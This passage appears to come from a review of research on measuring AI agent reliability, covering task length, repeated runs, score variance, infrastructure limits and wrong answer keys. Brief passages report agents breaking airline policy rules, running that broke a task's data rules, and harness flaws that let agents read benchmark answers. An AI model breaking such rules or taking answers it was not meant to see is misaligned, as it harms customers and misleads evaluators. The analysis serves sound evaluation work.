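Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they expected a person to take and planned three runs of each task in two harnesses. They completed 23,392 runs. In the simpler harness, average single-run success was:

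| Human time | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The study defines a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each task length, but its tables include only pass@1 and partial credit. The pass@1 averages imply that pass^3 is between 44% and 76% on the shortest tasks and between 14% and 52% on the longest. These ranges overlap, so the averages can't show how much pass^3 falls as tasks get longer.

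The type of work mattered as much as its length. In software engineering, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because a model can read long files quickly. A software task of similar length needs 15 to 25. The number of steps may therefore be a better guide to how hard a task is for an agent than the time it takes a person.

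Short tasks can also be a poor basis for choosing a model. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in about 75% of runs on the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Qwen3 succeeded in 34% and Llama in 55%. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on short tasks but fourth highest on the longest. Giving the models a notepad for recording findings didn't help on longer tasks, and six of the ten did worse with it.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors were independent. They treat a long task as four short ones, so a model that succeeds on 75.8% of short tasks should succeed on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on only 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, so the paper's results don't support the general claim.

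Limits on the runs may also have caused some failures. The researchers stopped a run after 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens (small pieces of text), which is more likely to affect long tasks. In an earlier trial, some free services reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%.

### Conditions still missing

None of these studies combines long tasks, faulty tools and repeated runs. ReliabilityBench uses short tasks, and the studies of longer tasks don't include deliberate tool faults. A company can't just add up the separate losses, because a tool fault may be easy to recover from in a three-step booking but ruin a day's work on a large program.

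The tests also start each run from prepared files. In deployment, a personal assistant that enters the wrong date in a calendar on Monday may rely on that entry on Thursday. *ShellBench* includes outdated records, but the developers put them there, so it doesn't measure how many errors an agent would make in its own records over a month of use.

In ShellBench and RealClawBench, the agent also gets its instructions at the start and works alone, whereas a real user might correct it or change the request halfway through. The work users ask for also changes over time. Lv and colleagues reran their selection process on 11,638 later sessions and obtained 34 new tasks with a slightly different mix of work, so a company would need to repeat the process regularly to keep its test up to date.

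Work that needs judgement is the hardest to include in evaluations. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and reports that performance drops substantially when graders assess the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

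## Do more capable agents become more reliable?

Each new generation of models can do longer and harder tasks, as METR's time horizons show. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether reliability has improved too, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, but their detailed scores are more mixed. On customer-service tasks, a recent model passes far more tasks without a single failed attempt than the oldest model did. The study's main consistency measure barely reflects this improvement, because an agent that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds.

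### Twelve measures in four groups

The study measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety in two to four ways each. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
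| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Closer to 1 the less that cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults ÷ ordinary success rate, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate |
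| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, counting only runs with a violation |

Outcome consistency is 1 for agent A and 0.04 for agent B, although both average 60%. An earlier preprint of the study used an incorrect formula for this measure. The online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), by the same researchers, explains that the old formula overstated the variation between runs, so every task with mixed results scored zero. Under the corrected formula in the June 2026 version, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

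To measure calibration, the researchers sort runs into groups by how confident the agent was. If group b contains n_b of the N runs, with an average confidence of c_b and a success rate of y_b, then:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Suppose agent B reports 60% confidence after every run. Its calibration is a perfect 1, but its discrimination is only 0.5 (counting ties as half), no better than guessing. If it instead reports 90% after each success and 30% after each failure, its calibration drops to 0.82 and its discrimination rises to 1. The Brier score, which reflects both, rises from 0.76 to 0.96.

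The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety stays separate.

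### How the tests worked

The study used two benchmarks, each with a single harness. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one short correct answer, and an agent may have to search the web, run code or read a spreadsheet to find it. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to 26 tasks after the researchers left out those with known faults.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, didn't offer this setting and ran with their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of them may have run with more randomness than the older ones.

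The paper describes five runs per task, but the published τ-bench scores for at least three models fit three runs per task. For example, GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, three for each of 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%.

For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, fragments and abbreviations such as "pls". For the environment test, software renamed fields and changed formats, so a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked for broken rules.

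### What improved and what didn't

The researchers found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench. The table compares the oldest model with two recent ones, using the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
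| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (not in overall score) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Reliability hardly improved on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives the model an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, 0.10 lower than on τ-bench, mainly because its consistency is 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, while an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

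Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in which types of action they took and how often. An agent might make the same kinds of lookups each time but in a different order, which makes its work harder to audit even when the result is correct. On GAIA's harder questions, costs became less predictable for most models, and Claude and Gemini models took many more actions.

Nearly all the models handled tool faults well, but the test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. According to the published pseudocode, these retries happen before the agent sees any error. The agent therefore sees a failure in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. In a task with ten tool calls, roughly four runs in five would contain no visible fault.

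Rewording requests lowered agents' accuracy more than technical faults did, especially on GAIA. The model with the highest overall reliability in *Benchmark: GAIA* normally answers 68.5% of the questions correctly, but its wording score of 0.77 means that it answered only about 53% of the reworded ones. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical faults better than rewording. The two results aren't really comparable, though, because every run in the wording test had a reworded request, while most runs in the fault test may have had no visible fault. GPT-4o could also have dropped a detail while rewording a question, which would count against the agent.

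Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. On τ-bench, however, the study's charts show that nearly all agents are still badly overconfident, and much of the improvement in calibration scores could come from higher success rates alone. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every run, whether or not the run succeeded, would score 0.31, 0.70 and 0.89 for calibration at the success rates of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, close to the models' actual scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89.

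Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent can recognize its failures, since a higher success rate doesn't automatically raise it. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, it has not improved noticeably, and some recent models do worse than older ones. The most accurate model on GAIA, at 79.2%, has a discrimination of 0.57. A company that sent this model's least confident answers to staff for review would catch only a few more errors than if it picked answers at random.

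The clearest gain was in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, above the 0.5 the researchers assign to a medium violation. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation.

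### Is a perfect agent automatically reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. They accept that enough capability would make separate measurement unnecessary, since an agent that succeeds in every run is perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. But when agents sometimes fail, two with the same success rate can behave very differently, as agents A and B do.

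The success rate limits how much outcome consistency can vary. An agent with an average success rate of *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². At a 60% success rate the minimum is 0.04, so consistency can take almost any value. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The reply is therefore strong for difficult tasks and much weaker for those that agents have nearly mastered, such as τ²-bench's telecom support.

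Harder benchmarks don't make the requests a hotel company gets from its guests any harder. If models keep improving while guests ask for the same things, agents will handle those requests more consistently, though it may take a long time for them to become consistent enough. A high success rate on a benchmark's wording also doesn't guarantee the same rate when guests phrase their requests differently.

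### Steady success and steady failure

The least accurate model on GAIA gets 12.9% of answers right, and the most accurate gets 79.2%. Both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. Rearranging the formula gives the average of p², the chance of succeeding twice in a row on the same question, as about 9% for the first model and 75% for the second. Both figures are slightly too high because they use the simple estimate.

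The τ-bench scores allow a more direct comparison. Each task was run three times. Its outcome consistency is 1 if all three runs had the same result and 1/9 if they didn't. We can therefore use the consistency scores and success rates to estimate how many of the 26 tasks each model always passed.

| Model | Outcome consistency | Always passed | Mixed results | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
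| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 between the first model and the last because the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five. Over the same period, the number of tasks passed every time rose from at most three to at least 18. This is a very large improvement in reliability in the engineering sense, which requires the agent to do the task correctly.

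Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure reliability separately from ability, and by that standard their finding of slow progress is correct. The finding matters to a company deciding which tasks to hand over to agents, since tasks with mixed results are the hardest to decide on. But if the old model always failed a customer's request and the new one always completes it, the customer would consider the new model more reliable, even though reliability measured this way has stayed the same.

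Steady failure may also help explain why smaller models often match or exceed larger ones on consistency. A model that succeeds only 12.9% of the time can't have an outcome consistency below 0.55, while a model that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. A model that improves from very poor to average can therefore become less consistent just because it now succeeds sometimes. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

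### Can the overall score support the conclusion?

The overall score has the opposite problem with predictability, because the Brier score depends heavily on the success rate. The imaginary agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.35 with Claude 3 Haiku's success rate and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. The two models actually scored 0.38 and 0.84. Predictability accounts for about 84% of the difference in their overall reliability, so most of the measured reliability gain on τ-bench could have come from greater ability. The paper describes its measures as independent of accuracy, but the predictability measure is not.

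Across all 15 models, more accurate agents tend to score higher on reliability. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, is about 0.9 when the tracker averages both benchmarks and about 0.75 on GAIA alone. One exception is a model that correctly answers only 25.7% of GAIA's questions but has an overall reliability of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's. The Brier score builds in part of these correlations, but they still don't fit well with the idea that reliability has not improved as ability has grown.

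How small a gain looks also depends on how much room there was to improve. Claude 3 Haiku already had a reliability score of 0.70 on τ-bench, which left only 0.30 to gain. GPT-5.5 closed about 62% of that gap, compared with about 74% of the gap in success rate. Reliability lagged, but by much less than the raw increases of 0.19 and 59 percentage points suggest.

Leaving safety out of the average is reasonable for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, since consistency doesn't make up for exposing a customer's data. It works less well for judging progress over time. If safety counted equally with the other three groups, the average would rise by 0.24 instead of 0.19 from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. Including safety would make almost no difference on GAIA, where every model scores at least 0.99 for safety.

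Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for the paper's description of an "industry-wide plateau". The paper acknowledges that they cover only a small part of what agents do, and that other harnesses could produce very different reliability profiles. A model's success rate can change a great deal with the harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a success rate of 77.8% for the model in Anthropic's Claude Code. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.2% for the same model in a harness built for the benchmark and 33.3% in Princeton's general-purpose harness, which the reliability study used for GAIA. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Code's advantage grew after they corrected some grading errors by hand.

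A faulty harness can distort reliability scores in either direction. Before the final version of the study, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel spreadsheet, and failing a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. Agents could also find the correct answers in a file they could access or in online copies of the benchmark. The researchers fixed these problems and published the changes. Their conclusion still held after the fixes and with the corrected consistency formula, which makes it more credible for these two benchmarks.

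### Later models and the engineers' view

The newest model in the tracker dates from May 2026. ThinkingBox and *ShellBench* include later models, but they measure repeated success rather than all four of Princeton's groups. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same single-run score but very different pass^20 scores, which supports the argument that ability alone doesn't determine consistency.

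*ShellBench* points more towards capability and reliability rising together. GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 is 78% of its single-run score, compared with 55% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 45% for GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three. Some of this difference is expected, because an agent that rarely fails is less likely to fail in any of three runs, but the advantage still matters to a company that needs repeated success.

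In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) agree with the Princeton group that average accuracy measures only capability. Like Lyu, they want failure and operating conditions defined, but they also require evidence from the exact system in use. If a company changes a prompt, model or tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

Princeton's overall score falls short of this standard. The hotel company can't use a reliability of 0.89 to work out how many bookings will go wrong in a month, because the score isn't tied to a time period or a mix of requests. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measures as a working approach for a field that has not yet agreed on what counts as a failure or what conditions an agent should handle. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, before its formal theory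 matured.

Pan, Hong and Xie would also count it as reliable behavior when a system recognizes that it can't support a conclusion and hands the case to a person. In the Princeton tests, the agent reports its confidence only after it has finished, so the results can show whether it could have known to stop, but not whether it would have done so.

### What the Princeton group recommends

The study makes four recommendations:

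- Evaluators should run tasks repeatedly, vary the wording and the environment, and retest at regular intervals, because an agent's surroundings change even when the agent doesn't.
- Developers should train and design agents for reliability directly.
- Organizations should set minimum scores before putting an agent into full use, and should report and analyze incidents afterwards.
- Requirements should be stricter for agents that act without human review.

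The second claim has independent support. Milletarì and Kundu found that a model became more consistent after further training even though it learned few new tasks, so developers can work on consistency. The researchers who made the claim have a weaker argument. They take the progress in calibration and safety as a sign that developers have been aiming for it, but they can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods private.

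The third requires choosing the measure carefully. A minimum outcome consistency of 0.8 would admit the GAIA model that gets 12.9% of answers right and exclude GPT-5.5, which scores 0.60. A company would do better to set a minimum for pass^k on its own tasks and use outcome consistency to see how many of the remaining failures it could avoid by routing certain requests to staff.

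## How much of a difference between scores is chance?

Most published agent scores come from running each task in the benchmark once. Running the benchmark again under the same settings usually gives a slightly different score. To judge a lead of one or two percentage points, a reader needs to know how much the same agent's score varies between runs.

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published the most direct measurement of how much scores vary by chance. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues screened by people, with unit tests to check each fix. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on each issue, for a total of 60,000 runs.

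The best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model and harness. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 23.9%, but a researcher who ran only one round could have reported a score as low as 21.4% or as high as 26.4%. The table shows each average, with the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical round falls from the average) in brackets.

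| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

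Chance can't explain the largest differences in the table, such as Devstral-2's 29-point advantage in nano-agent, but it could easily explain an improvement from 31% to 33% between two single rounds.

Results on individual tasks are much less stable than the average score. The gap between DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 in R2E-Gym (52.9% and 15.5%) means that about 37% of the tasks, or 187 of the 500, had mixed results in a typical set of five rounds, passing in some and failing in others. The overall score still had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because tasks that newly fail are largely offset by others that newly pass. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another coding test, where half of the 32 test cases had mixed results over five repetitions but the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

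### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, the same input can produce different outputs. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

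Once two runs differ by one token, they diverge further, because each token depends on the text before it. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

On one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. This doesn't prove that the change of verb decided the outcome, and many runs that diverge early still end with the same result.

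Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation of scores for any of the six pairings of model and harness. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

### How many rounds a comparison needs

A power analysis estimates how many rounds an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. If σ is the standard deviation between rounds and Δ is the true difference between two agents, the number of rounds for each agent is:

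n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between two equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 rounds per agent, while a 1-point gain takes about 36. A 5-point gain takes only two rounds per agent. On 500 tasks, the 2-point comparison requires 9,000 runs across both agents, and the 1-point comparison requires 36,000.

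These numbers depend heavily on σ. Across the observed range of σ, detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 to 51 rounds. A 95% chance of detecting a 2-point gain requires 15 rounds instead of 9.

Under the same assumptions, comparing one round of each agent can establish little. Two equally good agents would differ by at least 1 point in about 64% of such comparisons and by at least 2 points in about 35%. Only a lead of more than about 4.2 points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

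Small tests are even more vulnerable to chance. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The entire lead came from one task, where the difference was 0.300. After three repetitions, the two configurations had scored the same on that task every time, and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

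### Different runs or different tasks

The calculation above treats the 500 tasks as fixed. So does a confidence interval over runs, which estimates how much a score would vary if the agent attempted the same tasks again. An interval over tasks estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of tasks of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of uncertainty prediction noise and the second data noise.

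Agents A and B from the earlier example are the two extremes. Agent A always passes the same six of its ten tasks, so its interval over runs has no width, but it might pass only four of a new set of ten tasks, or eight. Agent B has a 60% chance of passing each task, so all the variation in its score comes from the runs.

If p is the success rate on a single task and P is the average over all tasks, the two sources add up as follows:

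P(1 − P) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)

The total is 0.24 for both agents, but it comes entirely from the first term for A and from the second for B. Dividing the total by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error of a score from one round.

For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the total standard error after one round is about 2.2 points. This is the square root of the sum of the squared errors from the runs (1.1 points) and the tasks (about 1.9). After ten rounds, a 95% interval that covers only variation between runs extends about 0.8 points either side of the 63.5% average. An interval that also covers the choice of tasks extends about 3.7 points either side, only slightly less than the 4.2 points after one round. Using the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different tasks would narrow the wider interval to about 1.3 points either side, but would require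 people to write more tasks.

Comparing two agents is easier because both attempt the same tasks, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. A paired comparison subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought standard statistical methods of this kind to language model evaluation. Wang estimates that on OpenAI's 164 Python problems, a model that solves about half needs a lead of 11 points for statistical significance without pairing. With pairing and repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Pairing requires both agents' results on every task, which a table of averages doesn't provide.

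Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the averages. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to √(P(1 − P)/N), where P is the success rate and N is the number of tasks. At a success rate of 63.5% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a lead needs to be about 4.2 points to be statistically clear.

Wang also criticizes the intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, because they account only for variation between runs. Such intervals are appropriate for predicting which agent would do better on a rerun of the same tasks. A hotel company wants to know how an agent will handle next month's requests, so it needs an interval that also accounts for variation between tasks.

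### One job, 52 times

A benchmark average combines many tasks, which smooths out much of the variation, but a company that gives an agent a single job faces all of it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this variation by repeating one programming job 52 times for each of six pairings of model and harness.

The agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve it. The researchers scored the result on a million flights the agent had not seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight as riskier than a punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

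After the researchers excluded ten of the 312 runs for breaking the task's data rules, the average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, so a team's result depended at least as much on which run it happened to get as on which pairing it chose.

When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible comparisons. To detect the widest gap between harnesses, they would have needed about 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3 and 113 on the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. They caution that they chose these gaps after seeing the results, which makes the required number of runs look smaller than it is.

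Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, at about 15 times the list price. With roughly 150 valid runs per model, this gain was far too large to be chance. But if a team had run each model only once, the smaller Flash model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

Three attempts can get a company a better program even when they can't show which harness is better. All 302 valid runs of the original six pairings improved on the starting program. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on a separate set of flights, raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as using the more expensive model did. These effects were measured on only one job, and their sizes may be quite different for others.

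### The machine that runs the test

Scores also depend on the computer the agent works on. Agents install software and run programs, so they can fail when memory runs short. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource limits.

At the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than at the strictest setting.

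Most of that gain came from agents using approaches that had previously been impossible. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing many data analysis tools. Under a tight limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the calculation themselves with Python's built-in functions. Tight limits therefore favor agents that use few resources, while generous limits favor agents that make good use of extra resources. Both are reasonable to test, but scores from tight and generous limits aren't comparable.

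The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure this.

Running more rounds doesn't correct for a difference in resources. If one agent always has more memory than another, it has that advantage in every round, and a narrow confidence interval across runs makes the comparison look more trustworthy than it is.

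In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's developers responded to such problems by changing 28 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the largest gains came where outdated software, unsuitable resources or faulty instructions had caused failures. For version 4.0 of the benchmark, they adopted Anthropic's method of running tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing resource limits that don't affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, and the leading models now rarely run out of time.

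### Reading a lead of one or two points

In Snorkel AI's list of the ten best agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the top three score 84.7%, 84.5% and 83.1%, with 95% intervals of 2.1 to 2.6 points either side. The difference between first and third is 1.6 points, with an interval of about 3 points either side, so the order could be due to chance. If these intervals cover only variation between runs, as Wang found for the benchmark's original paper, the real uncertainty is larger. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, and under Wang's rule, a lead from a single round would need to be about 7 points at this success rate. Similar caution applies to ShellBench, where 1.1 points separate the top three models on 100 tasks.

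A small lead may be real, although Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads below 3 points until they know that the agents ran with the same resources. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models on 555 customer-service and sales tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by five tasks, or 0.9 points, in the published ranking, and by 3.2 and 2.6 points in two more rounds. Three rounds are too few to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, but they make the lead more credible. Over the same rounds, GPT-5.5 moved from joint fifth to joint second and then third.

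Rankings in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, were similarly stable where the gaps between scores were large. Of the eight agents tested, the same ones placed first, second and last in all three rounds, even though the leader's score varied from 32.7% to 40.2%. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose average scores differ by 0.6 points, swapped places.

Whether to test if a one-point lead is real depends on how much money a point is worth. At 100 requests a day without human review, one more success per hundred earns the hotel company an extra $10 a day and saves it $200, for a total of $210. If results on its own 500-task test varied as much as those on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a one-point difference would take 36,000 runs and cost about $11,500 at 32 cents each, ShellBench's figure for Claude Opus 5.5. A real one-point gain would pay that back in about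 55 days. If an employee already catches every failure, the same gain is worth only $10 a day and the test would take over three years to pay for itself, so the company would do better to treat the two agents as equal and choose the cheaper one.

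## Does a passing grade mean the task was done?

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the answer key for the quiet-room task contains the right special request but wrongly shows the support ticket as open. An agent adds the request in every run and correctly closes the ticket in 95% of them. The grader fails those runs and passes the other 5%.

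If p is the share of runs the agent gets right, s is the chance that the grader passes a correct run, and f is the chance that it passes an incorrect one, then:

measured success rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With this answer key, s is 0 and f is 1, so the measured rate is 5% when the true rate is 95%. Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 2,000 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 95%. Princeton's outcome consistency score, (2p − 1)², doesn't reveal the error either, because it is 0.81 at both rates.

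### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench contained errors of this kind. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed all its airline and retail tasks for Amazon. In one airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate. An agent that follows the policy fails, and one that breaks it in the same way as the key passes. In a retail task, the key exchanges an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids.

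The review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out of their reliability scores. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems limited airline scores to about 70%, which implies that an agent could not pass about 15 of the tasks even if it did them correctly. Other tasks were ambiguous. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them.

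The researchers corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models again, averaging three runs of each task:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Clearer requests account for part of the improvement, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the answer keys.

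A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, but it raises the score of an agent that makes the same mistake. Repeated runs are a poor way to find wrong keys. Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 tasks with the 26 sound ones and found that accuracy and calibration were better on the sound tasks, but consistency did not reliably change. An ambiguous task can produce mixed results across runs, but these look like inconsistency in the agent.

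BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, has similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks that found errors in 68, or 34%. BIRD's developers changed 21 of the 68 in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 unchanged. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports corrections to 48 of another 100 random tasks. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the two samples, so the reviewers probably applied different standards.

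### Graders that pass bad work or fail good work

A grader can also misjudge an agent's work even when its answer key is correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such faults. The checklist covers task validity, meaning that an agent can pass only if it has the skill the task is supposed to test, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the agent did the task.

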